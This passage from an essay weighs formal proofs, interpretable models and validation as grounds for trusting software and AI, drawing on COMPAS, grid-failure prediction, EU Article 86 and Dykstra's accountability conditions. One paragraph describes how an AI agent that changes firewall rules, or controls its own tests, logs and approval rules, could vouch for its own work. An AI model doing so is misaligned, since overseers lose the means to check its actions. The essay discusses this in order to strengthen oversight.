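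People must also understand the assumptions behind existing evidence. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time an organization takes to recognize that a change has made its evidence out of date. Auditors could deliberately change a software dependency or a tool's permissions and see whether anyone identifies the claims that no longer hold. A proof has an advantage over a reviewer's memory because its formal assumptions are written down, though assumptions about the hardware or the users may not be.

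With trained models, reading can also help people find problems in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when people interpreted the results, found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and tried again. A proof about any of those models would not have revealed the errors in the records.

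### Investigating an accident

Suppose a machine with proved software injures someone. If the theorem is true and its assumptions held, the program did something that its specification allows. Investigators can therefore start with the specification, the assumptions and the unproved parts before reading the code. All 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in those places. If the Ariane 5 developers had stated their mistaken assumption about the rocket's horizontal speed as a precondition, investigators could have compared it directly with the flight data.

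This works only if someone recorded the inputs. Investigators can then also rerun the artifact on them. Shen points out that a model with fixed random seeds always gives the same output for the same input, unlike a human decision-maker. Investigators can change one input at a time and see when the outcome changes. For a trained network, this may show that a shadow on the road made the difference. It won't explain why training made the network sensitive to shadows, which the engineers who have to prevent the next accident will want to know.

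A correct program can still give a wrong result if its input data is wrong. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If people make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With a model that needed only two entries, the figure would be 2%. No proof about the software can catch a mistyped date of birth, but the person concerned could if they were allowed to see the form. Rudin counts this as a reason to prefer simple models. She adds that when an unreadable model is paired with a separate explanation model, investigators have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

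AI agents make the record harder to trust. In one of Dykstra's examples, an agent defends a company's network by changing its firewall rules. After an attack, the responders may see that a rule changed but not why the agent changed it, what evidence it used, or whether it was allowed to. He recommends that agents save this information as they act, and that an agent that makes a change not control the tests, the logs or the approval rules. Otherwise the agent would be vouching for its own work. Responders with a good record might still want to inspect the agent's neural network, but they would have much less need to.

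### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A pension office might pay each person a fixed amount for every year of work. If someone asks about their pension, the office can explain the rule and show them the years it counted. The software that calculates the pension may be heavily optimized and unreadable, but as long as a proof shows that it follows the rule, the explanation is faithful to what the software did. A readable specification with a proof is enough here, and arguably better than readable code, which the person probably couldn't follow.

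A trained model has no such rule behind it, so developers often train a second, simpler model to explain the first. Rudin objects that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

An explanation model may give the wrong reasons even if it makes the same predictions as the tool it explains. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an explanation model could use race to reproduce the predictions of a tool that never used it. A defendant could then be wrongly told that the tool rated him likely to be arrested because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race.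 A model that imitates COMPAS cannot establish whether COMPAS depends on race.

She would instead use models that people can read in the first place. A list of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a black box. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records. She acknowledges that deep learning performs much better on images, and that interpretability is harder to define for them. But she argues that developers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

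The case for trusting something without understanding it is most convincing in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If a tested black box finds more tumours than a readable model, choosing the readable one will lead to some patients' deaths.

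Higher accuracy on test images doesn't necessarily mean better health, because doctors may ignore a result they can't interpret or apply it to the wrong patient. A slightly less accurate model that doctors can interpret could then do more good. I don't see how anyone could settle by argument which effect is larger, but a trial can measure it by comparing how patients fare with each tool.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel side with validation. They consider a readable system provisional and unsuitable for high-stakes use until it has been fully validated, though regulators could allow trials under controlled conditions. They also cite research in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong. Relying on validation seems right for deciding whether to adopt a system. But a validation study describes a whole population, so a prisoner cannot learn from it whether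 the parole board had the right facts about him, or what would have changed the result. He also usually has no equivalent of the second test that a patient who doubts a scan can often get.

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. The EU's data protection regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set this right to apply from August 2026, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

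Article 86 does not require the model to be readable. An organization could instead describe the facts it used, how much weight it gave the system's output and who made the final decision. A certificate that the software meets its specification would not be enough on its own, because it contains no information about that particular decision.

### Giving someone responsibility for the unknown parts

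If people can't understand the whole artifact, they can at least keep track of which parts they don't understand. Dykstra sets six conditions for this:

1. The organization states what its knowledge covers and what it assumes.
2. Others can inspect the evidence without relying on the system that produced it.
3. A named person or role is responsible for each claim and decision.
4. Someone records what remains unknown.
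5. The people who have to act can use the information.
6. The organization updates all of this when the system changes.

A machine-checked proof helps a lot with the first two, for the properties it covers. The other four depend on how an organization works, and a proof can make them harder if people treat "verified" as a reason to stop asking questions.

One of Dykstra's examples is a software update that fixes a security flaw in an automatic insulin pump. Tests confirm that the old attack no longer works, but they may not cover what the pump does when its sensor is unreliable or the patient's blood sugar is already low. Dykstra would have the manufacturer list these gaps and link each one to an action, such as further clinical tests or a limited release. Whoever approves the update then needs enough time and evidence to judge the gaps, and the authority to refuse. In Dykstra's view, a person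 who can only approve or reject a recommendation they can't examine is not providing meaningful oversight.
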